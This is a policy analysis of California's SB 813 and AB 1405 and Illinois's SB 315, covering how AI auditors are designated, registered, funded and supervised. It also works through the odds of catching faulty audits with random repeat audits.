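SB 813 calls a designated auditor an independent verification organization, or IVO. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish how to apply, how it will choose IVOs and how it can suspend them. The agency must consider whether an applicant employs people with enough technical expertise and manages conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

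No company has to use one. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary in a release from his office.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarise the IVO's methods and describe changes in its governance and funding. It does not have to include what the IVO found in any model, so it might not show that the IVO had passed a dangerous one. The IVO can also redact trade secrets.

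### The auditor registry

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the final text of the registry law. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must be registered with the Government Operations Agency. The law defines such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could meet that definition by reading documents and interviewing staff, without running the model.

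To register, an auditor gives its contact details, any certifications, the laws it audits under and a description of its procedures. It does not have to pass an examination. The law requires the people on each audit to have the necessary skills between them, but the auditor is the first to judge whether they do.

Auditors may not check their own work or take on a client in which they have a financial interest. Anyone who worked on the relevant system for the client within the past 12 months can't help audit it. However, legislators weakened the rule on auditors going to work for their clients. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could give a client a favourable report and then immediately apply for a job there.

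The audit report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the state does not automatically receive a copy. The agency "may investigate" after someone alleges a violation, and can then obtain the information it needs. The report must describe the audit's limits, including any important evidence the auditor could not get, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years.

California's registry is slightly more likely to attract complaints than New York City's hiring law was, because AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct, and those employees are more likely to know about misconduct than a rejected job applicant is. But a company that paid for an audit and got a favorable report has no reason to complain that the audit was too lenient.

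The law treats a licensed accounting firm as meeting the independence and reporting requirements if the firm follows its profession's own rules. The Government Operations Agency must send complaints about such firms to the California Board of Accountancy. Accountants know a lot about evidence and conflicts of interest, but the board would need help to decide whether a firm had misread a frontier model's test results. The board warned in 2025 that the bill could produce inconsistent audits and overlapping regulators.

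### Who pays for the supervision

SB 813 came with no appropriation. The agency told legislators in August 2025 that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year for a website, programme staff, data management and complaint handling, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law may cost less, but even $5 million would pay for a ten-person evaluation team at the national center's rate, with over $1 million left.

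Registration fees are supposed to cover the reasonable cost of running the registry, and the agency may not charge more than that. If 25 auditors registered and the registry cost $5 million a year, each would have to pay $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a university laboratory or a five-person company probably couldn't. The agency would have to charge less and ask the legislature for the rest, or lose some of the small specialist auditors that California most needs.

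New York's approach seems better here. Frontier developers are much richer than the firms that audit them, so a fee on developers could fund serious supervision without shrinking the supply of auditors. California's fees also can't cover costs in the years before registration begins, and the legislature has to approve any spending from the fund.

### The Illinois alternative

Illinois required AI audits before anyone had set up a register of auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported it.

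According to the Assembly committee's comparison of the Illinois bill with California's, the auditor must state in each audit report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also list the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they saw. Developers must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit.

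The last two rows of the table show the biggest difference between the states.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer |
| Who hires the auditor? | The company | The company | The developer |
| Requirements for auditors | The agency's criteria for expertise and independence | Registration, a fee and rules on independence | Generally accepted auditing standards, and disclosure of conflicts |
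| What state officials see | A yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding | Registration details, and audit records if they investigate a complaint | The audit report |
| What the public sees of the results | Nothing required | Nothing required | A high-level summary |

In Illinois, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full audit report. Their staff could notice if an auditor spent three days on a company with thousands of employees, or never spoke to the people who test for biological risks. This access lets the state begin to supervise auditors, but only if its staff know what a thorough audit looks like.

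The Illinois audits also cover only whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, and nothing they must contain requires the auditor to run the model. A developer with a modest framework could pass every year. Neither state has adopted the much stronger system that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for in June 2026, under which qualified third parties would test powerful models for cyber, biological and other risks and the government could block unsafe ones.

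### Who would hire an auditor voluntarily?

Large developers will need auditors for Illinois whatever California does, and the same audit firms may register in both states. Further demand for audits in California will depend on what companies gain from them.

A company that is sued may want to show that it had its system audited. SB 813 makes such an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the system caused harm. This gives companies less incentive to seek an audit than the first draft's presumption of reasonable care, but it is probably safer. Under the presumption, a developer could have gained a great deal from a lenient auditor, and the injured person would have had to prove that the audit was wrong.

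The state could also create demand for audits through its own purchasing. StateScoop reports that a California executive order requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks including bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. An agency could ask a vendor to support its answers with a report from a registered auditor. Someone on the agency's staff would still need to read the report, because otherwise the vendor could satisfy the order with a reassuring document that nobody had examined.

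### Skills a state cannot hire

Private auditors could provide expertise that a state has trouble hiring. An auditing firm can recruit without a civil service examination and pay salaries close to those of AI companies. One firm can also serve a developer in several states.

But few such firms exist. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of conduct and enough resources. *AB 1405* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, responded by naming three existing firms, Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl, and crediting New York City's hiring law with creating much of the field.

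That is good evidence that a legal duty can create a market for auditors, but weak evidence that the market will be ready for frontier models, because the specialists who can audit those are much scarcer.

The shortage may be manageable for frontier models because so few large developers exist. If ten companies each needed five auditors for three months a year, the country would need the equivalent of about 13 full-time auditors. Far more companies have hiring, lending or medical software, so auditors would run short much sooner under a general audit requirement.

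A small market, however, makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Suppose a specialist firm has four frontier developers as clients, and each provides a quarter of its income. Both California laws prohibit the more obvious conflicts of interest, but a client can still choose a friendlier auditor the next year. The firm would know that it might lose a quarter of its income if it wrote a harsh report.

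Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Under the proposal, evaluators would also see the unredacted risk report of the company they are evaluating, have access to its most capable models, and be largely free to publish their disagreements. This would deal with much of the problem, but someone would still have to decide which evaluators to fund, and a state without technical staff would be poorly placed to do so.

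Supporters of AB 1405 often compare AI audits with financial ones, which companies also pay for. But after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Neither California law requires the state to inspect AI auditors in a similar way.

### Repeating one audit in five

A state could supervise auditors by repeating some of their audits without warning. Suppose a firm does one audit a year, always badly, and the state repeats one audit in five, chosen at random. The state has an 80% chance of skipping the firm in any given year, and about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of skipping it three years in a row.

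That calculation assumes that whoever repeats a faulty audit always notices the fault. The table shows how the result changes when this and the other assumptions vary.

| Share of audits the state repeats | Chance that a repeat reveals the fault | Faulty audits per year | Chance the firm escapes for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | Certain | One | 51% |
| One in five | One in two | One | 73% |
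| Two in five | Certain | One | 22% |
| One in five | Certain | Three | 13% |

If reviewers catch only half of the faults they look at, a bad audit firm has nearly a three-in-four chance of escaping. By this measure, doubling the share of faults that reviewers catch would help a state as much as doubling the number of audits they repeat. Random checks work much better against a firm with many clients, because each audit is another chance to catch it. If an auditor that fails a check loses its registration, the checks can also discourage careless work before anyone finds a fault.

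Repeating audits need not cost much. With ten audits a year, the state would repeat two. If each took two people three months, the work would take one person-year and cost between $141,000 and $350,000 at the rates used earlier, a small fraction of what the Government Operations Agency expected to spend on its registry. The state would probably have to borrow or share specialists, because one employee could not cover cybersecurity, biology and machine learning.

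The reviewer would need to do more than recheck the auditor's figures. If a developer had promised to test a model for cyberattacks before release, the reviewer could ask for the dated results, check that the released version was the one tested, and rerun a few tests with different tools. An auditor who had relied on the developer's summary would have trouble producing those results or confirming which version was tested.

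Neither state clearly has the power to do this at random. Illinois officials can read each audit report, but the right to see the developer's underlying materials belongs to the auditors. In California, registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, but the Government Operations Agency's stated power to obtain it is triggered by a complaint. The agency can adopt extra professional standards for auditors and might try to include random checks, though an auditor could argue that this went beyond the law.

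The agency would have a stronger position with IVOs, because auditors apply for that status voluntarily and the agency writes the criteria. It could require applicants to agree in advance to open their files for spot checks, and refuse any that did not. The developer would also have to consent, which it could do in its contract with the auditor. The agency has until January 2028 to settle the criteria.
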